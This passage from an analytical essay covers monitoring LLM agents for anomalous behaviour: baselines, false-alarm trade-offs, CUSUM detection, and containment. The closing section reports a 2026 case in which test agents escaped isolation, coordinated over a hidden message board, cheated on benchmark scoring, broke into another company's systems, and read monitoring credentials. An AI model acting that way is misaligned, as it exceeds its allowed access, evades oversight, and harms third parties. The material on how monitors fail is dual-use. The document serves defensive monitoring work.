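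A better description records only which steps have to come before which. Here that takes eight rules, because each of the four agents must search before reading and read before saving. All 369,600 sequences satisfy these rules, so they count as one pattern. If the catalogue agent compares the prices afterwards, four more rules require each save to come before the comparison.

An operator can learn such rules from past runs by keeping every "X before Y" that held in all of them. After only a few runs, some of these rules will be coincidences. For example, one agent's search comes before another agent's save in 95% of the possible sequences, even though neither step depends on the other. There are 12 such pairs. If all the sequences are equally likely, the chance that any of the 12 keeps the same order in all of 100 runs is at most about 7%. A hundred runs are therefore probably enough to learn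 the real rules, while learning the exact sequences would take hundreds of thousands.

As with TraceAegis's interchangeable tools, one bad run in the training data can remove an important rule, such as "budget check before order".

These rules can also miss conflicts between runs. Suppose a department has $1,000 left and two employees each request an $800 chair. If both runs check the budget before either places its order, both purchases pass. Each run follows the correct sequence of steps, but the department overspends by $600.

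*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes summary statistics instead of exact comparison, including entropy over tools. Entropy measures how evenly a run spreads its calls. If pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A normal purchase uses four tools once each, so its entropy is 2 bits. With 400 catalogue calls and one call to each of the other tools, entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, which makes the excess calls easy to spot. But a run that sends the order before checking the budget still has an entropy of 2 bits, because the calculation ignores the sequence of calls.

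### How normal behaviour changes

A baseline that fits today's runs may not fit next month's. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, warns that baselines for agents are "subject to change at any point".

Replacing the backbone model can shift the baseline a lot. On 50 coding tasks, Mehta found that GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average, Llama 27.9, Claude 53.3 and Gemini 81.8. GPT-5's step counts had a standard deviation of roughly 3 steps, about 30% of the mean, so if an operator switched from GPT-5 to Claude, the average run would be about 13 standard deviations above the old baseline. The agent could still have improved, because on the ten tasks for which Mehta reports success rates, Claude solved 58% and GPT-5 solved 32%. The backbone can also affect how well a detector works. In *MAADBench*,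 the same judge did much better on some backbones' traces than on others'.

Edited prompts and new tool lists also change the baseline. *Agentic AI Process Observability* reports that a manager agent given an empty list of tools still made some calls. The calls stopped after the researchers tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role. The most common behaviour in the first 290 runs was now a clear anomaly, and a detector using the old baseline might have flagged the corrected runs.

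A new mix of tasks can have the same effect without any change to the agents. Suppose an order for paper takes one catalogue search and an order for furniture takes 11. If 80% of orders are for paper and the rest are for furniture, the average is 3 searches. If the company then opens a new office and half the orders are for furniture, the average rises to 6.

Agents might also change gradually without any deliberate edit. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and accelerated over time. These results come from 847 simulated workflows and depend on the simulation's assumptions. They are a reason to check deployed systems for drift, but they don't show how quickly it happens there. An operator could check by repeating a fixed set of tasks every week and comparing the runs.

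### The cost of keeping a baseline up to date

Separate baselines for each type of task solve the problem of a changing mix. Orders for paper and furniture would each have their own normal number of searches. The cost is that every type needs enough runs of its own. To be 95% sure of seeing at least once a path that a share p of runs take, an operator needs n runs such that

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a path that 1% of runs take. A company that makes 20 purchases an hour can collect that many in about 15 hours, but a type of purchase that happens once a day would take about ten months. The company might have to start over after changing the prompt or model. Someone also has to sort requests into types. Ambiguous requests are the hardest to sort, and their runs vary the most even within a type.

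Comparing agents with their peers needs much less history. If an operator gives ten similar agents a new model on the same day, they all change together, and an agent that behaves differently from the other nine still stands out. Like BlindGuard, this method fails when most of the agents go wrong together. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and one of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. The agents that stayed out were in the minority, so a comparison with peers could have flagged them instead of the attackers.

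A rolling window computes the baseline from recent runs only, such as those of the last four weeks. It adapts to legitimate changes without anyone's approval, but it also adapts to slow misbehaviour. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an agent sends out 20% more customer records in a week than its average for the previous four weeks. If the agent sends 5% more every week, each week is only about 13% above that average, so the alarm never goes off. After a year, the agent is sending more than 12 times as many records as at the start. Comparing each week with a second baseline, frozen at the start, would trigger the alarm after four weeks. It would also flag legitimate growth, and a person would then have to review the change and approve a new baseline.

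Many agents also run too rarely for a short window to establish a baseline. According to Help Net Security, the security vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents and found that about 76% of those still enabled had not run in 60 days, so a 60-day window would contain no activity from them. Some may have been abandoned, but others run only once a quarter.

Resetting the alarm threshold after each model change prevents the many false alarms that the change can cause, but the detector has no reliable threshold until enough new runs come in, and the operator has to assume that those runs are good. If the new model skips budget checks from its first day, the detector will treat skipped checks as normal after the reset. A higher threshold can also miss problems that the old one caught. If normal runs grow from 10 steps to 50 and the operator raises the limit from 20 steps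 to 80, a loop that adds 20 steps to a run will probably go unnoticed.

Before switching models, the operator can replay past requests with the new model, running each one several times because a single run can't show how much the results vary. This takes computing power and requires simulated tools, since the test must not send real orders. Yagubyan warns that simulated tools with fixed results may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice.

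The last remedy does not need past runs. The agent declares a plan before it starts, such as "search two suppliers, check the budget, send one order", and the detector compares the run with the plan. This suits tasks that nobody has done before and can still be used after the model changes. The TechRadar article recommends a looser check of whether the sequence of actions still fits the agent's objective.

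A declared plan is only as good as the model that writes it. If the plan leaves out the budget check, a run without the check still matches the plan, so the operator also needs fixed rules for the most important steps. The agent should also write the plan before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL works this way, and the drop in the number of tasks it completes gives a rough idea of how much this restriction limits an agent. If the detector only raises alarms, the agent can still depart from its plan, but even a sensible change triggers an alarm. An operator could let the agent revise its plan, but would then need a way to tell sensible revisions from harmful ones.

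### Conflicting answers from security teams

In November 2026, the security vendor Abnormal AI published a survey about how companies establish baselines. According to IT Brew, the respondents were 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI led its announcement with the finding that 46% called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. The company has an interest in this result because it sells behavioural baselines for agents.

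Other answers were much more positive. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, leaving about one in seven in between. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, which include agents, than by people. IT Brew adds that 87% said behavioural baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation.

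Some of the conflict probably arises because many organisations have no baseline for AI agents. Only about half of the respondents reported maintaining one, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. If most of the organisations without one answered "not at all effective", they would account for much of the 46%. The 87% also includes users and other systems, so it can be high even if agents are poorly covered.

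These answers don't show whether the baselines work, because the respondents rated their own organisations and the published results don't include how many planted or real anomalies the organisations' detectors caught. The respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines.

A survey by another vendor, Salt Security, gives a reason to doubt the more confident answers. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports in *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」* that the survey covered professionals at more than 380 organisations in 2026. Only 12.5% of the organisations could trace all their agents' actions from the first instruction to the final result. In more than 60%, finding out what a particular agent had done the day before took hours or days of manual work. A team in that position would struggle to establish what the agent normally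 does. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and an organisation can have a good baseline for some agents without tracing all of them.

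## How false alarms trade against early detection

A detector can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but an abnormal run continues in the meantime. This trade-off is harder for agents in daily use than published tests suggest, because harmful runs are rare in most working systems and a detector has to check each run many times to catch them early.

### Rare harm and mostly false alarms

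Precision, the share of alarms that are true, follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the clinic test by Liu and colleagues, TraceAegis had a recall of 0.963 and an implied false positive rate of about 0.033. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are abnormal | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
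|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,815 | 165 | 97% |
| 1% | 96 | 327 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 330 | 3% |

The detector performs equally well in all three rows. The third row has about as many false alarms as the second, so reviewers do nearly as much work to find a tenth as many real problems.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described a hypothetical small site whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Drawing on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to have lost faith in a detector by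 the time half its alarms were false, though nobody had tested this in computer security.

As a rule of thumb, half of the alarms are true when the false positive rate equals the recall times the base rate. If one run in 1,000 is abnormal, TraceAegis would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be true, 34 times lower than its rate in the clinic test. Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector has reached that level. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 normal runs with no false alarms, and the clinic test apparently had 300.

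### Harmless runs that look suspicious

The false positive rate also depends on which normal runs the detector sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested a simple detector with a good AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in its training data. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, about 15 of them true. At that rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

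The same study tested AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge that checks whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31.3% on another, where about a quarter of the harmless runs were hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second. An operator who relied on the first benchmark's false positive rate could badly misjudge how many alarms to expect.

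Figures from real work are rare, but the cloud data company Snowflake has published some. It reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Reviewers confirmed 3.4% of the alarms, and at most 8% could have been true. Most of the rest came from legitimate work that resembles an attack step by step, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting and reviewing defences. Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions. The figures also don't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

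Another version of Snowflake's account, undated but apparently later, leaves out the 610 sessions and gives more favourable results. The detector now has a fast first stage and a second stage that takes into account what the user is authorised to do. On about 12,000 runs from engineering staff, it flagged three users. Snowflake confirmed one case, in which an agent ended a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two users were doing software development that looked like a network scan. The company now processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36.

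The precision figures of 3% and 33% aren't comparable, because the first counts sessions and the second counts users. The 33% also comes from one confirmed case out of three, which is too few to estimate the true share reliably. The new flag rate is better evidence of improvement because it limits reviewers' work, but Snowflake doesn't report how many of the daily flags turn out to be real.

The first version also mentions fast models with 98.2% accuracy. High accuracy can be misleading when abnormal runs are rare. If 1% of runs are abnormal, for example, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

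### A check at every step

As with mistaken refusals in Claude Code's auto mode, false alarms add up over a run when a detector checks every step. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal run of n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each step has one independent check with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3.9% for a purchase with four steps and 39.5% for a run with 50 steps. To keep the chance for the 50-step run at 1%, each check would need a false alarm rate of 0.02%.

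Checks on the same run are rarely independent. If an employee asks for 400 prices, the catalogue agent will look abnormal at every step, so that run can have many false alarms while other runs have none. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, the share of 50-step runs with a false alarm could be from 1% to 50%, depending on how the alarms cluster.

An operator can avoid guessing by setting the threshold from good runs, as with a detector that scores only finished runs, but using the highest step score in each run. This controls the share of runs with a false alarm, no matter how the steps depend on one another. But long runs have more chances to reach a high score, so a threshold fitted to runs of mixed lengths is too high for short runs, and the detector misses abnormal steps in them.

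### The CUSUM test

A detector can add up weak evidence over several steps instead of judging each step alone. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, now known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, with a monitor that tracks a stream of scores to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms.

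Let p₀(x) be the probability of observing x at a step of a normal run, and p₁(x) its probability in an abnormal one. The test starts at S₀ = 0 and updates its score at each step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

The logarithm is positive when the observation is more likely in an abnormal run than in a normal one, and negative when it is less likely. The score never falls below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour cannot build up a negative total that would mask later abnormal behaviour. The alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

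Suppose 5% of an agent's calls are unusual in normal operation, and 30% are unusual once something has gone wrong. An unusual call adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the score, and an ordinary call adds ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31. If the agent makes an ordinary call, an unusual one, another ordinary one and then two unusual ones, the score goes 0, 1.79, 1.49, 3.28, 5.07. With a threshold of h = 4, the alarm goes off at the fifth call.

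Once something has gone wrong, the score rises by an average of

0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31 = 0.32

per step, so it takes roughly h/0.32 steps to reach the threshold. That is about 12 steps for h = 4 and 19 for h = 6.

In normal operation, the chance that the score rises from zero to h before returning to zero is at most 1/eʰ. Each run from zero takes at least one step, so false alarms are at least eʰ steps apart on average. This bound is conservative, and in this example the actual mean gap is about 11 times as long.

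| Rule | Mean delay | Guaranteed mean gap between false alarms | Actual mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every unusual call | 3 steps | – | 20 steps |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 12 steps | 55 steps | About 600 steps |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 19 steps | 403 steps | About 4,600 steps |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 adds about seven steps of delay and cuts false alarms by a factor of more than seven. This is a good trade for an agent that makes thousands of calls, but useless for a purchase that ends after four, unless the operator carries the score over from one purchase to the next.

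The test can also miss misbehaviour milder than the kind it was designed to detect. If the share of unusual calls rises from 5% to 14%, for example, the score still falls on average. Only a chance run of unusual calls can then raise an alarm, though this will happen sooner than in normal operation.

The calculation assumes that each call is independent of the one before it. In real runs, one furniture order might produce several unusual calls in a row and push the score over the threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests comparing each observation with what the preceding steps made likely, which requires a more detailed baseline.

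### Alarms on live agents

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM alarms on agents that used real tools. An operator seldom knows how an abnormal run will behave, so Dubey's monitor doesn't need p₁. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict what each step will look like, including its text, the actions taken and the model's uncertainty about its words. The monitor then adds up how surprising each step is:

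Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise on a standard scale and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each kind of measurement and uses the largest, so that steady measurements don't dilute a change in another. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run, allowing false alarms in 5% of runs.

Adding up evidence across steps helped more when more of the run was left after the failure began. Dubey compared the cumulative monitor on 1,002 runs with planted failures against a simpler one that uses only the current step's score. The cumulative monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps were left at the start of the failure, and 40 points higher when nine or more were left.

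On runs collected by another research group, the monitor had a reasonable AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures within the 5% budget. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first serious error, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more. The monitor caught about half of those longer runs. Ranking runs well is therefore little help when they usually end before enough evidence accumulates.

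A false alarm budget applies only to the system on which the operator measured it. Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, then moved it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. There it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance at ranking abnormal runs above healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents raised its AUROC to 0.885.

### Evidence that appears late

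No alarm threshold can detect a failure before there is evidence of it. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn in failed conversations and agent runs was to the failure. Depending on the dataset, only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. An early alarm on such runs is therefore partly a guess based on the type of task.

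These ratings concern failures such as an unsolved customer problem, whereas a security breach can be obvious from its first call. The models that produced the ratings also knew how each run ended. Still, the pattern is consistent with *MAADBench*, where most detectors caught the first error in a chain less often than later ones.

Baidya and colleagues treat the decision to raise an alarm as a choice between accuracy and speed. Their detector tries to maximise

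α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

where the operator chooses α between 0 and 1. A high α favours waiting. They suggest that a safety-critical system might want early alarms, while a busy support desk might care more about avoiding false ones. Operators can change α without retraining the detector, for example during a week when mistakes would be especially costly. On one set of tasks in a simulated household, the best accuracy was 94.6%, but on tasks with software tools it was 76.8%, so some failures stay hard to predict even for an operator who is willing to wait.

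How researchers label training data affects how early a detector raises the alarm. If they label every step of a failed run "failing", the detector learns to flag the good steps before the error as well. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected and treating the steps before it as valid.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, apply a similar idea to multi-agent systems. After each step, their detector reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the responsible agent. They trained it on pairs of records that differ by one step. The shorter record ends just before the decisive error, so the correct output is "continue". The longer one includes the error, so the correct output is an alarm. When they trained the model in a single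 stage, it learned to call everything safe.

Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model was better than larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at flagging the right step. However, about 41% of the runs Dubey used from their collection were failures, so the detector's precision would be lower where failures are rare.

### Costs and the best threshold

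The right compromise depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a needless stop costs $10 in lost work, and each alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, or another $10, so a false alarm costs $20. Suppose also that something goes wrong once in every 10,000 steps. The table shows the total cost per 10,000 steps for each of the three rules above, rounded to the nearest $100, under three assumptions about how much each step of an abnormal run costs before the alarm.

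| Rule | False alarms | $5 per missed step | $100 per missed step | $5,000 per missed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every unusual call | 500 | $10,000 | $10,300 | $26,700 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 17 | $400 | $1,500 | $60,300 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 2 | $100 | $1,900 | $95,000 |

If each missed step is a catalogue search that wastes $5, the operator should wait for strong evidence. If each missed step leaks $100 worth of data, h = 4 is better. If each one loses $5,000, 500 false alarms are worth accepting.

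A formula gives the best threshold directly. Let K be the cost of a false alarm, c the cost of a missed step, λ the chance per step that something goes wrong, and D the average rise in the score afterwards. If the mean gap between false alarms is A × eʰ, the cost per step is about

λch/D + (K/A)e⁻ʰ

and the lowest cost is at

h = ln(KD / (Aλc))

In the example, D is 0.32 and A is about 11, so the best thresholds are roughly 7.1, 4.1 and 0.2. The operator doesn't need exact costs because the formula contains a logarithm, so doubling the estimated cost of a missed step lowers the threshold by only 0.7.

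The formula gives the five-hundredth alarm the same weight as the first, which is unrealistic when people review them. At Snowflake's volume of 18,000 runs a day, a false positive rate of 3.3% would produce 594 false alarms, or 99 hours of review at ten minutes each. Even if the company could pay for this, reviewers who see almost only false alarms are likely to start dismissing the true ones. Reviewing 0.2% of runs would take at most six hours. An operator with one reviewer may therefore do better to set the threshold by how many alarms that person can read carefully.

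### Calls that cannot be undone

For many harmful actions, the loss doesn't grow step by step. An order file with bank details does all its damage in a single call, so the detector has to decide before the call runs. Let p be the probability that the call is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, s the cost of a needless stop and r the cost of a review. Holding the call for review is worthwhile if

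pL > r + (1 − p)s, or p > (r + s) / (L + s)

If r and s are $10 each, an order for paper that the company can cancel for $50 is worth holding only if the chance that it is wrong is more than one in three. If a wrong call would cause an unrecoverable $10,000 loss, the operator should hold it when the chance that it is wrong is only one in 500.

With a threshold that low, almost every hold is needless, which is acceptable only if few calls qualify. Holding every order would make the reviewer check every purchase, but an order to an address that no earlier run has used may come up only a few times a month. The low threshold should therefore apply only to rare calls like this, with a higher one for the rest of the run.

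### Screening in two stages

A second detector can check the first one's alarms before anyone sees them. If the two make independent mistakes, the pair's recall is the product of their recalls, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. Both false positive rates are small, so multiplying them sharply reduces false alarms.

Speed and cost usually determine the order of the stages, as in Google's and Anthropic's detectors. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small detector that takes 32 milliseconds per decision, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for LLM judges.

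The results depend heavily on the accuracy of the second stage. Dubey first assumed a judge that confirms 90% of real failures and 2% of false alarms, then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recognised 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. The table shows each judge used after a first stage with TraceAegis's rates, for 10,000 runs of which 100 are abnormal.

| Detector | Abnormal runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
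|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 96 | 327 | 23% |
| With the assumed judge | 87 | 7 | 93% |
| With the measured judge | 53 | 17 | 76% |

The measured judge still removes most false alarms, but it also dismisses nearly half the true ones. Dubey found a similar loss in a simulation. With the assumed judge, the two-stage system detected 82% as much as a judge that read every step. With the measured judge, it detected only 43% as much, though it still used only about 6% as many judge calls as reading every step.

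The judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which a tool returned corrupted content. On the same set of runs, the monitor caught every case of corrupted content. If the judge could cancel alarms, it would therefore throw out most of the monitor's correct alarms about corrupted content. An operator could let the judge cancel only the kinds of alarm it has proved good at checking, and send the others straight to a person.

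Snowflake's second stage has information that the first lacks, such as the user's role and authorised scope. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the system first identified risky activity for every tester and then issued no alerts, because their work was authorised. Adding such information is a better reason for a second stage than rechecking the same trace. However, someone who misuses a broad authorisation may also look legitimate.

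### Checks with almost no false alarms

Moving a threshold only exchanges one kind of error for another. A check that uses better evidence can reduce both. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates the total an agent reports from the tool results it received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. On the same runs as the CUSUM monitor, the results were:

| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
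|---|---|---|
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a separate test on 120 new runs is more convincing. In that test, the two checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. A third check, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. This puts its false positive rate below about 0.2%, a bound that few other tests of agent detectors can establish. It caught 46% of the cases with corrupted content, nearly always within one step.

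These checks work because the tasks have a correct total and a known list of calls, much like the rule that every order needs a budget check. They can't catch a false price that the supplier's database returns in the correct format. For a task with no known total or required steps, the operator still has to choose a threshold.

### Graded responses

A false alarm does less harm if the response is mild, so an operator can act early on weak evidence with a mild response and keep severe responses for strong evidence.

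| Response | In the purchasing system | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Mark the run for later review | Almost none |
| Slow down | Wait a minute between catalogue searches | A late order |
| Ask | Have the employee confirm a new address | An interruption |
| Halt | Stop the run before the order goes out | An unfinished purchase |
| Quarantine | Take away the submission agent's access | No orders until someone restores it |

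In the CUSUM example, the system could slow the agent and ask a person at h = 4, and halt the run at h = 6. It would slow a normal agent about once every 600 calls and halt it about once every 4,600. If something went wrong, the system would ask the person at about the 12th call afterward and halt the run at about the 19th. If the agent normally makes one call a second, a one-minute wait between calls gives the person about seven minutes to answer before the halt, instead of seven seconds. Somayaji's Linux detector slowed suspicious programs for much the same reason.

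Another mild response is to have the agent try again. Dubey returned flagged runs to their last fact-gathering step and reran them from there. Repeating the steps fixed 16% of the failures, while telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45%. Over all 120 runs, this feedback raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none. If the detector had flagged correct runs, some retries might have introduced new errors. Retrying rarely helped when a tool was broken, since the agent received the same bad result again.

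At the severe end, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends an automatic sequence once an anomaly passes a set severity:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on it, so that they switch to a safe alternative.

The copy comes first so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own logs. Revoking the credentials matters because an agent that is only stopped can restart with the same identity and permissions. AWS also wants responders to be able to quarantine or restore an agent by hand, and suggests requiring more than one person to approve a restoration.

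AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes. That is much faster than waiting for someone to notice, but an agent that makes one call a second can make 120 calls in two minutes, so quarantine only limits how long an incident lasts. A false alarm is also more disruptive because restoring the agent requires approvals. In the purchasing system, mistakenly quarantining the only submission agent would stop every department's orders until two people agreed to lift the quarantine. The threshold for quarantine should therefore be higher than the threshold for halting a single run.

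## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In the two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised two alarms about the agents' activity. Staff investigated both, but the attack still went ahead. Several incidents of this kind became public in 2026. For each, investigators have since worked out which signals were in the logs, who noticed them and how long they took to notice.

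### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into target software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet, found logins for Hugging Face that people had left exposed, and entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. By July 13 they had downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark would score them.

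Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its logs held plenty of evidence, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the end of the agents' access on July 13. The agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a daily log review could easily have come too late.

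OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on July 19, an automatic alarm flagged unusual calls to access-control services. The calls came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, in an attack unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI traced the attack nine days after the break-in by following up an alarm about something else and comparing records with Hugging Face.

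The July 19 alarm was also followed by a delay. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

### Earlier signals at OpenAI

The agents downloaded software packages from an internal server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.

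On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable, which triggered another alarm the next day. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline that day, and OpenAI brought up a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

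OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not see its significance, when they dealt with the compromised server. Yet one team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it on June 27. The detectors and the people reading the alarms had found much of the problem, but the information did not reach those who could have connected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

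OpenAI doesn't explain the decision of June 27, but the nature of the test probably made it harder. Scanning a network is ordinary work for an agent that is supposed to hack something, so the important detail was where it was scanning. Similarly, most of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged turned out to be authorised work.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers an urgent alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the June 27 run would have stopped unless someone could show that it was harmless. However, false alarms that staff cannot identify in time now interrupt research too.

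METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the information about the dates of these alarms and the decisions that followed comes from OpenAI itself.

### A message board among isolated agents

Agents set up new message boards on the rebuilt server, and the main one began on the evening of July 8. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

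Each post was a small operation on a server that the agents had permission to use, but the pattern across agents was clearly abnormal because isolated agents should not exchange any messages. Every link between them would have been new in an execution graph. Even an alarm set at 1,000 messages would have gone off on the first night, about two days before the break-in.

The messages were mixed in with entries from other uses of the server, so a monitor could count them only if it recognised them as messages. Identifying the senders would have been harder because, before the rebuild, many of the agents had used the same login and were hard to tell apart in the server's records. METR identified senders by matching posts with the agents' transcripts.

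A detector that took its baseline from this server in July would have treated cheating as normal behaviour. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the server's storage on July 20, it held about 20 million entries, including about 1.2 million from the message board. In a sample of the rest, METR estimates that less than 5% looked like legitimate use, and most of the others related to cheating on the tests. A fixed rule against messages between isolated agents would have avoided this problem because it does not need a baseline.

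OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent was not meant to share, had risen sharply. Counting messages would also have missed this change, because a monitor had to read the messages to detect it.

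### Evidence in the agents' reasoning

The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. A language model reading that reasoning in real time would have had direct evidence of the problem.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11. Even if responders had taken five and a half hours to act, as they did on July 19, they would have begun stopping the runs about 18 hours before the first extraction.

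This is reasonable evidence that the monitor can recognise an attack like this one. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and does not give a false positive rate. That rate matters because the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a false alarm on 1% of runs would mean 200 false alerts, each with a 30-minute deadline.

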